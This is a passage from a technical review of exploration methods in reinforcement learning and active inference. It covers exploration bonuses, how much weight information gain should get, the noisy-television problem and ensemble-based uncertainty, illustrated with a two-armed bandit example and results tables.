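Neither method deliberately takes an action that is known to give no reward in order to gain information. In the T-maze, an agent using Thompson sampling samples a model in which the cheese is on one side and goes there. It never visits the cue, because that isn't the best move under any model it could sample.

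Kolter and Ng designed the Bayesian exploration bonus to replace looking ahead to what the agent will learn. The agent plans with its present belief, as an open-loop planner does, but adds 2*H*²/(1 + *n*) to the reward for each action. *H* is the number of steps it plans for, and *n* is its total count for that action in that state, including the counts it started with. One more observation can change its predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + *n*) in total, which limits how much learning can improve its later choices. Kolter and Ng prove that the bonus is large enough to cover that improvement. The agent therefore never underestimates what the Bayes-optimal policy could achieve, and its overestimate shrinks as it gathers data.

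With high probability, the agent performs within a chosen margin of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, that number is proportional to the number of state–action pairs times *H*⁶ divided by the square of the margin. This guarantee supports using the bonus as a substitute for planning, but it requires a very large bonus. In a test with five states and *H* = 6, the guarantee required a coefficient of 72, but 2.5 worked best in practice. Kawaguchi and Sato later proposed a fast method in *Prior-Free Exploration Bonus for and beyond Near Bayes-Optimal Behavior* that doesn't require Dirichlet counts and comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy as long as the prior isn't badly wrong.

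Kolter and Ng's bonus shrinks at the same rate as parameter information gain, which is about 1/(2*n*) after *n* tries of an action with two outcomes. The bonus therefore works like information gain with a weight of about 4*H*² units of reward per nat, where *H* is the number of steps ahead. This weight grows with *H*, as the value of learning does, whereas active inference keeps it at 1.

An agent that matches the Bayes-optimal policy can still miss the best action. Kolter and Ng show this with a known arm and a slightly better unknown arm. After *n* pulls, an agent's estimate of an arm is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. If the agent's exploration bonus shrinks faster than that, unlucky pulls can push the better arm's score below the known arm's, and the agent then never tries it again. In their example, this happens at least 15% of the time. The Bayes-optimal policy can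 make the same mistake, because with a limited horizon it may not be worthwhile to find out which arm is better.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove the corresponding result for information gain. If an agent always picks the highest-scoring action with a fixed information weight, its regret can grow in proportion to *T*. Suppose an arm gives a reward about half the time. After 100 pulls, the next pull's information gain is about 0.005 nats and the typical error in the estimated probability is 0.05. After 10,000 pulls, the gain has fallen by a factor of 100, to 0.00005 nats, but the error has fallen by only a factor of 10, to 0.005.

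Their corrected bonus is the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible future rewards and a logarithmic factor. Regret then grows roughly as √*T*. When the reward stays fixed, this guarantee is still weaker than that of Bayes-UCBVI, a confidence-bound method that considers only the uncertainty affecting future reward. But when an adversary sets a new goal for each episode after seeing the agent's data, Bayes-UCBVI can have almost linear regret, while the corrected bonus keeps its guarantee because it measures uncertainty about the whole model.

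In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable result for expected free energy. They prove that an agent learns consistently and has bounded cumulative regret if its curiosity, the weight it places on information gain, is high enough for the problem. Too much curiosity causes needless exploration. This result need not conflict with Kandemir and Çelikok's, because the guarantee holds only under that condition.

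**Information-directed sampling.** Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use information gain without putting a fixed price on it. At each step, the agent chooses its action, or its probabilities of taking different actions, to make this ratio as small as possible:

(expected regret of the next step)² / (expected information gain about which action is best)

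In the two-armed problem, an agent that knew which kind of arm it faced would expect 0.7 from one pull. The unknown arm's expected regret is therefore 0.2, and its ratio is 0.2²/0.193 = 0.21. The safe arm's regret is only 0.1, but it gives no information, so its ratio is infinite. No mixture of the two arms has a lower ratio than the unknown arm alone, so the agent pulls the unknown arm. After one failure, the lowest ratio comes from pulling the unknown arm with probability one in seven and otherwise pulling the safe arm.

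The guarantee works because the agent can learn only a limited amount about which action is best. If it accepts large regret only when it gains information, it eventually runs out of information to gain. Russo and Van Roy's bound on regret grows with the initial entropy of the best action, so good prior knowledge lowers the bound. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) uses the same ratio to bound regret in problems with a continuous range of actions.

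The next table compares these methods in the two-armed problem. UCB1 and Kolter and Ng's method do not use the fact that the unknown arm's probability is either 0.8 or 0.2, which puts them at a disadvantage.

| Method | Expected reward over 4 pulls | Long-run average per pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-loop planner | 2.400 | 0.600 |
| Information bonus, weight 1 | 2.442 | 0.675 |
| UCB1 | 2.000 | 0.700 |
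| Thompson sampling | 2.335 | 0.700 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus, *H* = 4 | 2.000 | 0.700 |
| Information-directed sampling | 2.382 | 0.700 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 2.452 | 0.700 |

Over four pulls, all the methods that eventually find the better arm earn less than a planner that never explores. Their guarantees apply to long runs, and none of them accounts for how few pulls remain. The plain information bonus does best of the substitutes, partly because of the scale of the rewards. If every reward were twice as large, trying the unknown arm would lower the expected reward by 0.2 and still gain only 0.193 nats of information, so the same agent would never try it.

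## How much weight information should get

The information weight is the number of units of reward that one nat of information gain counts for. Neither reward nor information gain determines it. Rewards may be dollars, food pellets or points in a game, and multiplying them all by ten leaves the most rewarding policy unchanged. Nats measure how much a belief changes, regardless of what the belief is about or whether anything depends on it.

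### The weight hidden in the preferences

Active inference seems to avoid the choice by fixing the weight at 1, but the choice is hidden in the preferences. When turning rewards into preferences, Wei also considers a more general form, exp(λ × reward), in which a larger λ makes the agent prefer high rewards more sharply. The quantity the agent maximises is then, apart from a constant:

λ × expected reward + information gain

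Dividing by λ leaves the ranking of actions the same and gives:

expected reward + (1/λ) × information gain

The information weight is therefore 1/λ. As λ increases from very small to very large, the agent goes from pursuing almost only information to pursuing almost only reward.

So far λ has been 1, and the agent in the two-armed problem has pulled the unknown arm. Setting λ = 2 has the same effect as doubling every reward. The information weight falls to 0.5, and the agent takes the safe arm. The preferred probability of getting nothing also falls, from 18% to 9%. Few designers would have an opinion on which probability is right, but in this problem the choice between them determines whether the agent explores.

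Learning systems can be very sensitive to the weight on an exploration bonus. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tests bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations, which are cruder than information gain but also need a weight. On tasks with a penalty, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million training steps, while agents with one reached it within a few thousand. The best weight tried was 0.03, and at 0.1 learning collapsed in both types of agent tested.

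### What the two-armed problem requires

An agent that looks one pull ahead tries the unknown arm if it values 0.193 nats of information more than the 0.1 of expected reward it gives up. This requires an information weight above 0.52, so an agent with a weight of 1 tries the arm even on the last pull.

After one failure, the unknown arm's expected reward is 0.28 below the safe arm's, and another pull would provide only 0.126 nats of information. The agent will therefore try the unknown arm again only if it gives information a weight above 2.2. The weight must exceed 8.1 after two failures and 31 after three.

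In this problem a success and a failure cancel out, so the agent's belief depends only on how far one outnumbers the other. All weights between 0.52 and 2.2 therefore produce exactly the same behaviour, as do all weights between 2.2 and 8.1. The table gives the expected total reward for each range:

| Information weight | When the agent gives up on the unknown arm | 1 pull | 4 pulls | 10 pulls | 100 pulls |
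| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.52 | Never tries it | 0.600 | 2.400 | 6.000 | 60.0 |
| 0.52 to 2.2 | Failures lead by one | 0.500 | 2.442 | 6.463 | 67.2 |
| 2.2 to 8.1 | Failures lead by two | 0.500 | 2.248 | 6.308 | 68.7 |
| 8.1 to 31 | Failures lead by three | 0.500 | 2.102 | 6.037 | 68.9 |

The best constant weight on information rises with the number of pulls. With four pulls, even that weight yields less expected total reward than the Bayes-optimal 2.452, because the agent still returns to the unknown arm after one success and one failure.

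The weight that would make the bonus for the first pull equal the value of its information rises with the number of pulls left. It is 0 with one pull left, 0.21 with two, 0.50 with three, 0.79 with four and 2.9 with ten, so no constant weight is right in every case.

Wei suggests that an active inference agent with a suitable information weight λ will pursue the Bayes-optimal policy. This is more plausible when there is no deadline and the agent discounts future rewards, because the best choice then depends only on its belief. In the two-armed problem, some constant weight always works under those conditions. If the agent discounts by 10% per pull, any weight between 0.52 and 2.2 gives the Bayes-optimal policy. If it discounts by 1%, the weight has to be between 8.1 and 31. But finding the right range requires the calculation that the information bonus was supposed to replace.

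### Enough weight to keep learning

Without solving the whole problem, a designer might at least ask how much weight keeps an agent from giving up too early. The guarantee that Li and colleagues prove in *Curiosity is Knowledge* rests on a condition they call "sufficient curiosity". Their agent gives each outcome a *shortfall*, a number that is zero for the outcome it wants and positive for anything worse. It then picks the action with the highest value of weight × information gain − expected shortfall. The condition is:

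weight ≥ the smallest ratio of expected shortfall to information gain among the available actions

When this holds, at least one action scores zero or more. The agent picks the action with the highest score, so the expected shortfall of its choice is at most the weight times the information gain. The agent can't gain more information than it lacked at the start, which limits the total shortfall.

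The first theorem is about learning which of several hypotheses is true. To bring the agent's average probability for the false hypotheses down to ε, it is enough to take *T* steps, where

*T* ≥ (largest weight used × initial entropy) / (*A* × ε)

*A* is the smallest margin, over all steps, by which the false hypotheses predict a larger shortfall than the true one does. The second theorem covers optimising an unknown smooth function from noisy measurements. It bounds total regret by the sum of three terms: the largest weight multiplied by the most information that *T* measurements could provide, a term for errors in estimating the function, and a term for errors in the agent's own idea of its shortfall. Both bounds get worse as the weight rises, so the smallest weight that satisfies the condition gives the best bounds.

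But this smallest weight grows as the agent has less left to learn. In the two-armed problem, the shortfall can be defined as 1 minus the reward. At the start, the unknown arm has an expected shortfall of 0.5 and a pull offers 0.193 nats of information, so the weight must be at least 2.6. If the arm then pays out three times in a row, the expected shortfall falls to 0.21 and the next pull offers 0.0125 nats, so the weight must be at least 17. After a fourth payout, it must be at least 63. By then the agent is nearly sure which arm is better and is already pulling it, yet the required weight keeps rising.

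No fixed weight can satisfy the condition for long here. The agent can gain at most 0.693 nats in total, and every pull has an expected shortfall of at least 0.2, so a weight of 10 can't be guaranteed to meet the condition for more than about 35 pulls. Raising the weight to keep meeting the condition makes the theorem useless. If every pull pays out, the bound on the probability of the false hypothesis never drops below 1.5, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, even though the agent's actual probability for that hypothesis is 1.5% after three payouts.

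The regret bound has the same weakness whenever outcomes are noisy. In the simulation that Li and colleagues use to test the bound, noise alone gives every measurement an expected shortfall of at least 0.04, even at the best point. If the condition holds throughout, the first term of the bound must be at least as large as the total of these shortfalls, which is at least 0.04 × *T*, so the bound can't show that average regret falls towards zero.

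The learning theorem also depends heavily on *A* being positive. If the unknown arm is the 0.8 arm, the false hypothesis predicts a larger shortfall and the margin is 0.6. If it is the 0.2 arm, the false hypothesis predicts a smaller shortfall and the theorem doesn't apply.

The experiments give better guidance than the bounds. In a small test with six possible states and four actions, only one of them informative, learning was reliable only when the weight was high enough. In the noisy optimisation problem, Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6. Among the weights that were high enough, smaller ones gave less regret. A power-grid design problem with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 showed the same pattern. Regret levelled off only with enough weight, and any extra weight increased the regret accumulated along the way.

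Another set of tests simulated a sensor measuring a chemical plume. Depending on the task, the agent had to find the source, estimate the wind, or work out which of several sources were active, while avoiding readings that would saturate the sensor. With each successive task, the readings revealed less about the unknown and the agent needed a larger weight on information. Raising the weight too far made its estimates worse again. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate weight, raising it only if information gain stays small, and stopping when the estimates no longer improve.

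They also recommend lowering the weight as the agent becomes more confident. The two recommendations conflict late in learning, when information gain is small because the agent is confident. The agent has to distinguish having little left to learn from having a poor source of information. For example, the first pull of an arm that gives a reward either 55% or 45% of the time provides only 0.005 nats, even though the agent is completely unsure which rate is correct. A higher weight may not help even then. If a safe arm worth 0.6 is available, a higher weight would only make the agent give up reward to learn which of two lower rates the uncertain arm has.

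### A minimum on information gain

A designer could instead specify how much the agent should learn and let the weight follow. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, gives a planner a minimum amount of expected information gain. The planner assigns each plan a probability proportional to its prior probability times

exp(expected log-preference + weight × information gain)

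and solves for the smallest weight that meets the minimum on average. There are three possible cases:

- If plans chosen for their preferences alone already provide enough information, the weight is zero.
- If they don't, but some plan provides more than the minimum, exactly one positive weight meets it.
- If no plan provides more than the minimum, the weight grows without limit, and Kouw caps it at 1,000.

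A solved weight of exactly 1 reproduces expected free energy.

In the two-armed problem, a planner that looks one pull ahead and uses no information term chooses the unknown arm with probability 47.5%. Its expected information gain is 0.092 nats, so any required minimum gain below that leaves the weight on information at zero. A minimum of 0.101 nats gives a weight of 1, and no plan can meet a minimum above 0.193 nats.

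Keeping the minimum fixed while the agent learns causes the same problem as sufficient curiosity. With a minimum of 0.1 nats, the weight starts at 0.91 and rises to 12.7 after one failure. After two failures, the expected information from a pull is only 0.045 nats, so the weight jumps to the cap. The agent then abandons the unknown arm only when failures outnumber successes by six. If the unknown arm is the 0.2 arm, reaching that point takes ten pulls on average, each with an expected reward 0.4 lower than a pull of the safe arm.

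Kouw compared this planner with standard expected free energy and with Q-MDP, which plans for reward as if its uncertainty will resolve at no cost. One task was the T-maze with a cue. In another, a grid, the cue is at the end of a dead-end corridor, several steps away from both possible goals. Each planner had 200 trials per task:

| Task and planner | Reached the reward | Visited the cue | Average return |
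| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-maze: Q-MDP | 82% | 79% | 1.22 |
| T-maze: expected free energy | 100% | 100% | 1.92 |
| T-maze: minimum information | 100% | 100% | 1.92 |
| Grid: Q-MDP | 37% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Grid: expected free energy | 45% | 0% | −0.10 |
| Grid: expected free energy, new preferences | 99.5% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Grid: minimum information | 84% | 100% | 0.83 |

The grid results are weaker evidence for a minimum information weight than they first appear. The standard planner failed because the preferences described the goal poorly, and increasing the information weight only partly made up for this. The preferences gave a probability of 0.998 to a reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to nothing happening. A step without a reward therefore scored 6.9 nats less than a step with one, while the cue could supply only 0.69 nats. Because waiting was also as bad as losing, the standard planner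 took a chance on the nearest goal. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was worse than waiting, the standard planner visited the cue every time and did better than the planner with the minimum, which sometimes hesitated in the corridor after reading the cue.

In each trial of the third task, the agent had time either to visit a cue that revealed where the reward was or to test a gate that led to an unknown place. It remembered what it learned about the gate between trials. The planner with the minimum tested the gate in each of the first 29 trials and found the reward in 34% of them. It then switched to the cue and succeeded every time, for an overall rate of 90.5%. Standard expected free energy, with its lower weight, last tested the gate in trial 15 and succeeded in 95.5% of trials. An agent that already knew the gate visited the cue from the start and found the reward in every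 trial. The larger weight led the agent to learn more about the gate, but this didn't help it find the reward in this task.

Kouw presents the weight as "solved rather than tuned", but solving for it still requires choosing a minimum amount of information. Kouw sets this minimum to the entropy of the agent's preferences, reasoning that the agent should make outcomes as informative as its preferences require. Entropy is a strange measure of that requirement because it is high when the agent would accept many different outcomes, which is no reason to need more information. In the two-armed problem, the preferences have an entropy of 1.02 nats, over five times the information one pull can provide.

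The problem is plainer on the grid, where the agent had no preference about its position, its heading or what the cue showed, and each indifference raised the minimum. The preference about rewards contributed only 0.016 nats per step. No plan could reach the total, so the weight stayed at its cap of 1,000, which Kouw chose by hand. When Kouw based the minimum on the reward preference alone and varied that preference's entropy, the weight moved from zero through 1 to the cap, and the agent went from gambling to always visiting the cue. The method works for enforcing a minimum, but a sensible minimum would have to come from the decision the agent faces, such as the 0.69 nats needed to know which goal holds the reward.

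### Changing the weight over time

If information loses value as a deadline approaches, the obvious remedy is to lower its weight. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in HORIZON, an agent for the competition game Lux AI Season 3. Two teams move spaceships around a map they can only partly see, in a series of five matches. Some of the rules, including which tiles score points, are hidden and change between series but not within one. An agent can therefore use what it learns in the first match in the four that follow, but anything it learns in the last match is useful only until that match ends.

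HORIZON gets a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the hidden rules and the scoring tiles. The bonus's weight falls in equal steps from the first match to the fifth. Over 500 series, HORIZON won 72% of its matches, and its win rate rose by 16 percentage points between the first match and the last. Without the bonus, it won 66%, and its win rate rose by 8 points. This is good evidence that the bonus helped the agent adapt. But Shih and colleagues didn't compare the falling weight with a constant one, so the schedule might not have contributed to the gain.

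In the two-armed problem, a schedule that lowers the weight in equal steps from 1 to 0 over four pulls earns the agent the full Bayes-optimal 2.452. The agent tries the unknown arm first. By the third pull, the weight is 0.33. If the agent has had one success and one failure, it would need a weight of 0.52 to try the unknown arm again, so it takes the safe arm. The starting weight must also suit the length of the task. With the same schedule over two pulls, the agent still tries the unknown arm and earns 1.14 instead of 1.2.

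A schedule can also depend on how much the agent knows. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two quantities to get the weight at each step. The first is a typical ratio of expected shortfall to information gain among the informative actions. It makes the two terms comparable in size and rises when information is scarce. The second is the share of the agent's initial uncertainty that remains, times a constant called the gain. It brings the weight back down when the agent has little left to learn. This sensibly addresses the conflict in the advice from *Curiosity is Knowledge*.

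With a gain of 1, the weight in the two-armed problem is 2.6 at first, 3.9 after one failure and 5.5 after two. The agent therefore tries again after the first failure and gives up after the second. With a gain of 0.5, it gives up after the first failure. The designer still has to choose the gain, and neither part of the formula accounts for how many pulls are left.

Li and colleagues tested the schedule on three monitoring tasks, in which an agent takes sensor readings before someone acts on them. The agents already got credit for how much the next reading was expected to improve the later decision, so even with an information weight of zero they counted the value of information one reading ahead. The best constant weight was 0.1 for finding the source of a plume, 0 for sending out a response team when mistakes in some areas were especially costly, and 5 for deciding which of several suspected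 sources to repair. The third task required repeated checks on weak, unlikely sources that could do a lot of harm, which an agent looking only one reading ahead probably undervalued.

The schedule was less sensitive to its settings than a constant weight. Of the schedule settings tried, 44% came within 5% of the best result for the task, compared with 20% of the constant weights. However, the schedule did worse than a high constant weight on the repair task, which required sustained curiosity.

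Kandemir and Çelikok reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that the weight should rise, because information gain falls faster than the agent's errors do. An agent that repeats a task over many episodes may use plain information gain with a constant weight. For its regret to grow only as the square root of the number of episodes, that weight must be at least proportional to the same square root, unless the agent starts out extremely optimistic. Their corrected bonus automatically raises the effective weight per nat with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action, so the weight is ten times as high after 10,000 tries as after 100.

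The two conclusions are compatible if we consider the whole bonus, which is the weight multiplied by the information gain. With Kandemir and Çelikok's rising weight, the bonus still shrinks, but slowly enough for an agent with a long future to recover from early bad luck. A falling weight makes the bonus shrink faster than the information gain. This suits an agent with only five matches to play, because it has little time to benefit from retrying an option that has done badly.

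## Which uncertainty should count

The weight on information multiplies a measure of learning, and the choice of measure matters as much as the weight. A bonus can reward an agent for being surprised, for reducing its uncertainty about its model, or for reducing only the uncertainty that is relevant to a decision.

We can distinguish these measures by adding two displays to the running example, each of which shows heads or tails when the agent looks at it. Looking replaces a pull and gives a reward of 0.5 whatever the display shows. The fair-coin display tosses a coin that the agent knows is fair. The unknown-coin display tosses a coin that comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. Nothing else in the problem depends on either coin.

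The expected surprise of an outcome is its entropy. Uncertainty that more data could remove is *epistemic*, or reducible, and the rest is *aleatoric*, or irreducible. The unknown coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, of which 0.193 are reducible and 0.500 would remain even if the agent knew the coin's bias. The fair coin has the same entropy, but all of it is irreducible.

| | Expected reward | Surprise (nats) | Information gain (nats) | Reward plus surprise | Reward plus information gain | Worth of the information, four pulls left |
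| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe arm | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Unknown arm | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 1.193 | 0.693 | 0.152 |
| Fair-coin display | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.193 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Unknown-coin display | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 1.193 | 0.693 | 0 |

An agent that gets a bonus for surprise can't tell the unknown arm from the displays at first, and it does worse as it learns, because the fair coin never becomes less surprising. If it discovers that the unknown arm pays 20% of the time, that arm scores 0.700 while the fair coin still scores 1.193, so the agent watches the coin forever and gets 0.5 per look when it could get 0.6. With a weight above about 1.6, it would prefer the fair coin even to an arm known to pay 80% of the time.

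A bonus for information gain makes the fair coin unattractive, but the unknown coin ties with the unknown arm and beats the safe one. The waste is limited because the agent eventually learns the coin's bias. It prefers the display to the safe arm until the counts of heads and tails differ by two, which takes about three looks on average, and it loses 0.1 units of reward per look. With a hundred such displays, it would lose about 29 units. Salience and novelty both count information whether or not anything depends on it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds a third kind of information gain, about a model's structure, which does the same.

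### The noisy television

The fair coin is a small version of the *noisy television problem*, in which an agent rewarded for its prediction errors stays in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next image. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) also gives a coin flip as an example of the problem.

The problem appeared soon after Schmidhuber's first curious controllers. One later remedy measured prediction errors only in features of the scene that the agent could affect. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails when the agent has a remote control for a noisy television, because the static then depends on its actions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a simulated maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and confirmed that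 the thought experiment describes a real problem.

A recent test compares several rewards under controlled conditions. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a 30 × 30 grid in which every cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern. In the other half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The agent trains a model to predict the pattern from the cell's position, and its only reward is intrinsic. After 35,000 steps, the model's average errors on the learnable half were:

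| Intrinsic reward | Error on learnable cells |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the pixels | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the position | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the learnable half. The two novelty rewards use random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network and the reward is its copying error. This worked acceptably when the reward was based on the agent's position but failed when it was based on the pixels, because random pixels are always new.

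### Rewarding improvement

In 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded *learning progress*, the improvement in an agent's predictions. Static should earn no such reward, because predictions of it never improve. Yet in the grid, the one-step version of learning progress did worse than moving at random.

One-step learning progress can be positive even when the model's predictions get worse, because it tests the model on the observation it has just learned from. Suppose an agent doesn't know that a coin is fair and starts with a count of 1 for heads and 1 for tails. It sees heads and raises its prediction of heads from 50% to 67%. The new prediction reduces its surprise at that same toss from 0.693 to 0.405 nats, which looks like progress. But because the coin is fair, its expected surprise at the next toss has risen from 0.693 to 0.752 nats. A single observation is also a very noisy measure of improvement.

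Bhaskara and Wang's solution is a second network, the critic, which learns to estimate the error in each place after an update. The agent's reward is its current error minus the critic's estimate. The critic's task is easier than the main model's because it needs to learn only how hard a pattern is to predict. By step 400, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent moving at random.

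When the critic underestimates the noise, the agent keeps returning and the critic gets more data, which corrects the estimate. An overestimate is more dangerous because it makes a learnable place appear to offer little to learn, and the agent may not return to collect the data that would correct the error. The test used only one small, open grid, where random movement is a strong competitor, and did not include ensembles.

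Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure progress using a second network that predicts how large the previous model's error would have been. The reward is that prediction minus the current model's error on a fresh observation. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is at least proportional to information gain and is zero exactly when information gain is zero. They call it a monotone indicator of information gain, but the lower bound still allows a large reward for a small gain.

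Their experiments are more persuasive. In one, an agent controls a car in a valley and can also take an action that freezes the car and produces random readings. Without that action, an agent rewarded for learning progress visited 77% of the possible situations, and one rewarded for disagreement within an ensemble visited 91%. With the action available, the figures were 67% and 61%, so learning progress had the advantage only when there was noise. It also did best in four of six tests on Atari games, which included games with and without added noise. When the researchers added noise to Space Invaders, the score for learning progress fell by only 4%, while the method that had done best without noise scored nothing.

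### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately on the same task. The agent's bonus is the difference between their predictions. With enough data on the fair coin, the models should all predict 50%, so they agree even though none of them can predict the next toss. For a coin with little data, their predictions may differ. Disagreement can therefore stand in for information gain when maintaining an exact Bayesian belief would take too much computation.

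If the bonus is calculated separately for each step, a plan that returns to the same unknown junction earns the full bonus on every visit, as it does with the frozen counts in Waldeck's planner. By the chain rule, the information from a whole plan is the sum of what each step adds beyond the agent's past data and the earlier steps of the plan.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, approximate that sum. Their reward, called Conditional Information Gain, uses five networks and imagined plans of 15 steps. At each step, it records how far each network's prediction is from the group's average, and compares these deviations with those at earlier steps. The reward is:

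ln(disagreement now + noise allowance − disagreement already explained by earlier steps)

The noise allowance comes from the ensemble's past prediction errors. Suppose it is 1 and the disagreement at some junction is 9. The reward for the first visit is ln 10 = 2.30. If the plan returns to the same junction, the first visit already accounts for 8.1 of the disagreement, which leaves 0.9, so the reward for the second visit is only ln 1.9 = 0.64. The reward would be 2.30 again at a different junction where the networks disagree by the same amount but in an unrelated way.

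An ensemble of five networks represents only five hypotheses, so an agent can learn at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, by finding out which one is right, and a single detailed observation may be enough to settle this. Joseph and colleagues avoid this limit by keeping the total size of each disagreement and discarding its direction. Without this change, a four-legged robot's exploration of a maze stalled early. But the change also means that the reward is neither an upper nor a lower bound on information gain, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

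They compared it with six other rewards on 12 tasks, with five runs each and no external reward. Half the tasks involved finding keys, opening doors and crossing rooms in small grid worlds, and the other half involved simulated robots. Five of the 12 had a noisy television that the agent could control, meaning that one of the agent's actions redrew part of the picture at random. For example, in two of the grid worlds, the "drop" action recoloured the floor.

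The most similar method is Plan2Explore (2020), which uses the same ensemble but rewards disagreement separately at each step. In a seven-room maze without noise, the new reward led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. In the three noisy grid worlds, only these two methods succeeded more than a few times, and the new reward did better in all three. On a task chosen at random from the whole set, the new reward had more than a 79% chance of beating any given rival.

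It was not the best method on every task. A method that spreads out the states it visits had about twice as many successes in a maze with locked doors and hidden keys, though its performance collapsed when the researchers added noise. On an easy robot task, Plan2Explore finished exploring first.

Joseph and colleagues say that ensembles are immune to random distractors "by construction". Their results don't fully support this, because Plan2Explore did worse in the robot maze when its walls changed colour. The car experiment by Hou and colleagues also counts against the claim, since the ensemble there lost a third of its coverage.

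### How a model mistakes noise for something learnable

Exact information gain would not have these problems. The agent that doesn't know the coin is fair and starts with counts of 1 and 1 expects to gain 0.193 nats of information from its first look, which is reasonable, since the coin might have been biased. With an information weight of 1 and a safe arm worth 0.6, the agent looks exactly three times, whatever it sees, and then always takes the safe arm.

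This calculation needs a belief that correctly records how much evidence the agent has. Large neural networks don't keep such counts. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists four causes of poor predictions: too little data, randomness in the world, a model that lacks information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is a good reason to explore, but all four produce the same kind of error. For example, when a model is too simple to represent a complicated but regular pattern, its errors look like those caused by randomness.

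Ensemble disagreement can misstate an agent's uncertainty about its model. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses two extreme cases. If training determines the model completely, all members of the ensemble end up the same and their disagreement falls below the true uncertainty. If the data leave the model partly undetermined, the members disagree because they started from different random weights. The estimated uncertainty is a variance, so starting weights with twice the spread of the agent's prior make it four times too large, and half the spread makes it four times too small. The estimate is right only if the designer draws the starting weights from the prior and trains the members in a way that preserves their link to it. Ordinary ensembles fall between the two cases.

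This may be why noise can still attract an agent that uses an ensemble. A television that keeps showing new images gives the networks a constant supply of inputs on which they haven't been trained to agree.

The usual method of separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction as the total and the average entropy of its members' predictions as the irreducible part. The difference is the reducible part. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite ensemble can't produce some combinations of the two estimates. For example, if two models predict heads with an average probability of 99%, the furthest apart they can be is 98% and 100%. The method then counts 0.049 nats as irreducible and only 0.007 as reducible, even if the agent has hardly any data. With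 100 models and the same average, one could be certain of tails and the rest certain of heads, and the method would count all 0.056 nats as reducible.

Christensen and colleagues use this limit to help explain why estimates of reducible uncertainty shrink as models grow. An information weight that suits a small network may therefore be too low for a large one that has just as much left to learn. Adding members to the ensemble reduces the problem.

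The two estimates also tend to rise and fall together. *Position* (2025) cites an ensemble of image classifiers in which they were almost perfectly correlated, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites correlations of at least 0.88 on another set of images. The second paper also reports the objection that correlation doesn't prove the method has failed, because the images that are hardest to classify may also be the ones with the least training data. But no current method fully passes the stricter test that the objectors propose. These results show a weakness in the estimates, but they come from image classification and don't measure how much it harms an exploring agent's performance.

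### Information that bears on the decision

An agent with a perfect estimate of information gain would still watch the unknown coin. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the "curse of curiosity". A complex environment may contain more information than an agent could collect in its lifetime, and most of it won't help. The paper quotes Howard's remark that losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. Similarly, *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that watching the noisy television has no value of information, however large the prediction errors.

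One answer is to give the agent a *learning target*, a function of the environment that it should try to learn instead of everything. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a good target requires little information and leads to a policy that loses little reward. In the running example with a hundred unknown coins, learning the whole environment takes 101 bits, one for each coin and one for the unknown arm, while learning which arm is best takes only one.

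If the bonus counts only information about the best arm, pulling the unknown arm still earns 0.193 nats, while looking at the coin earns nothing. Their scores are now 0.693 and 0.5, which breaks the tie in favour of the unknown arm. Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling uses this target. So does Hennig and Schuler's entropy search (2012), which looks for the highest point of a function that takes a lot of time or money to measure. It chooses the measurement that is expected to reveal the most about where that point is.

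The best action can itself be too much to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, give the example of learning perfect Go on a mobile phone. They let the agent calculate its own target by minimising:

information needed for the target + β × expected loss of reward

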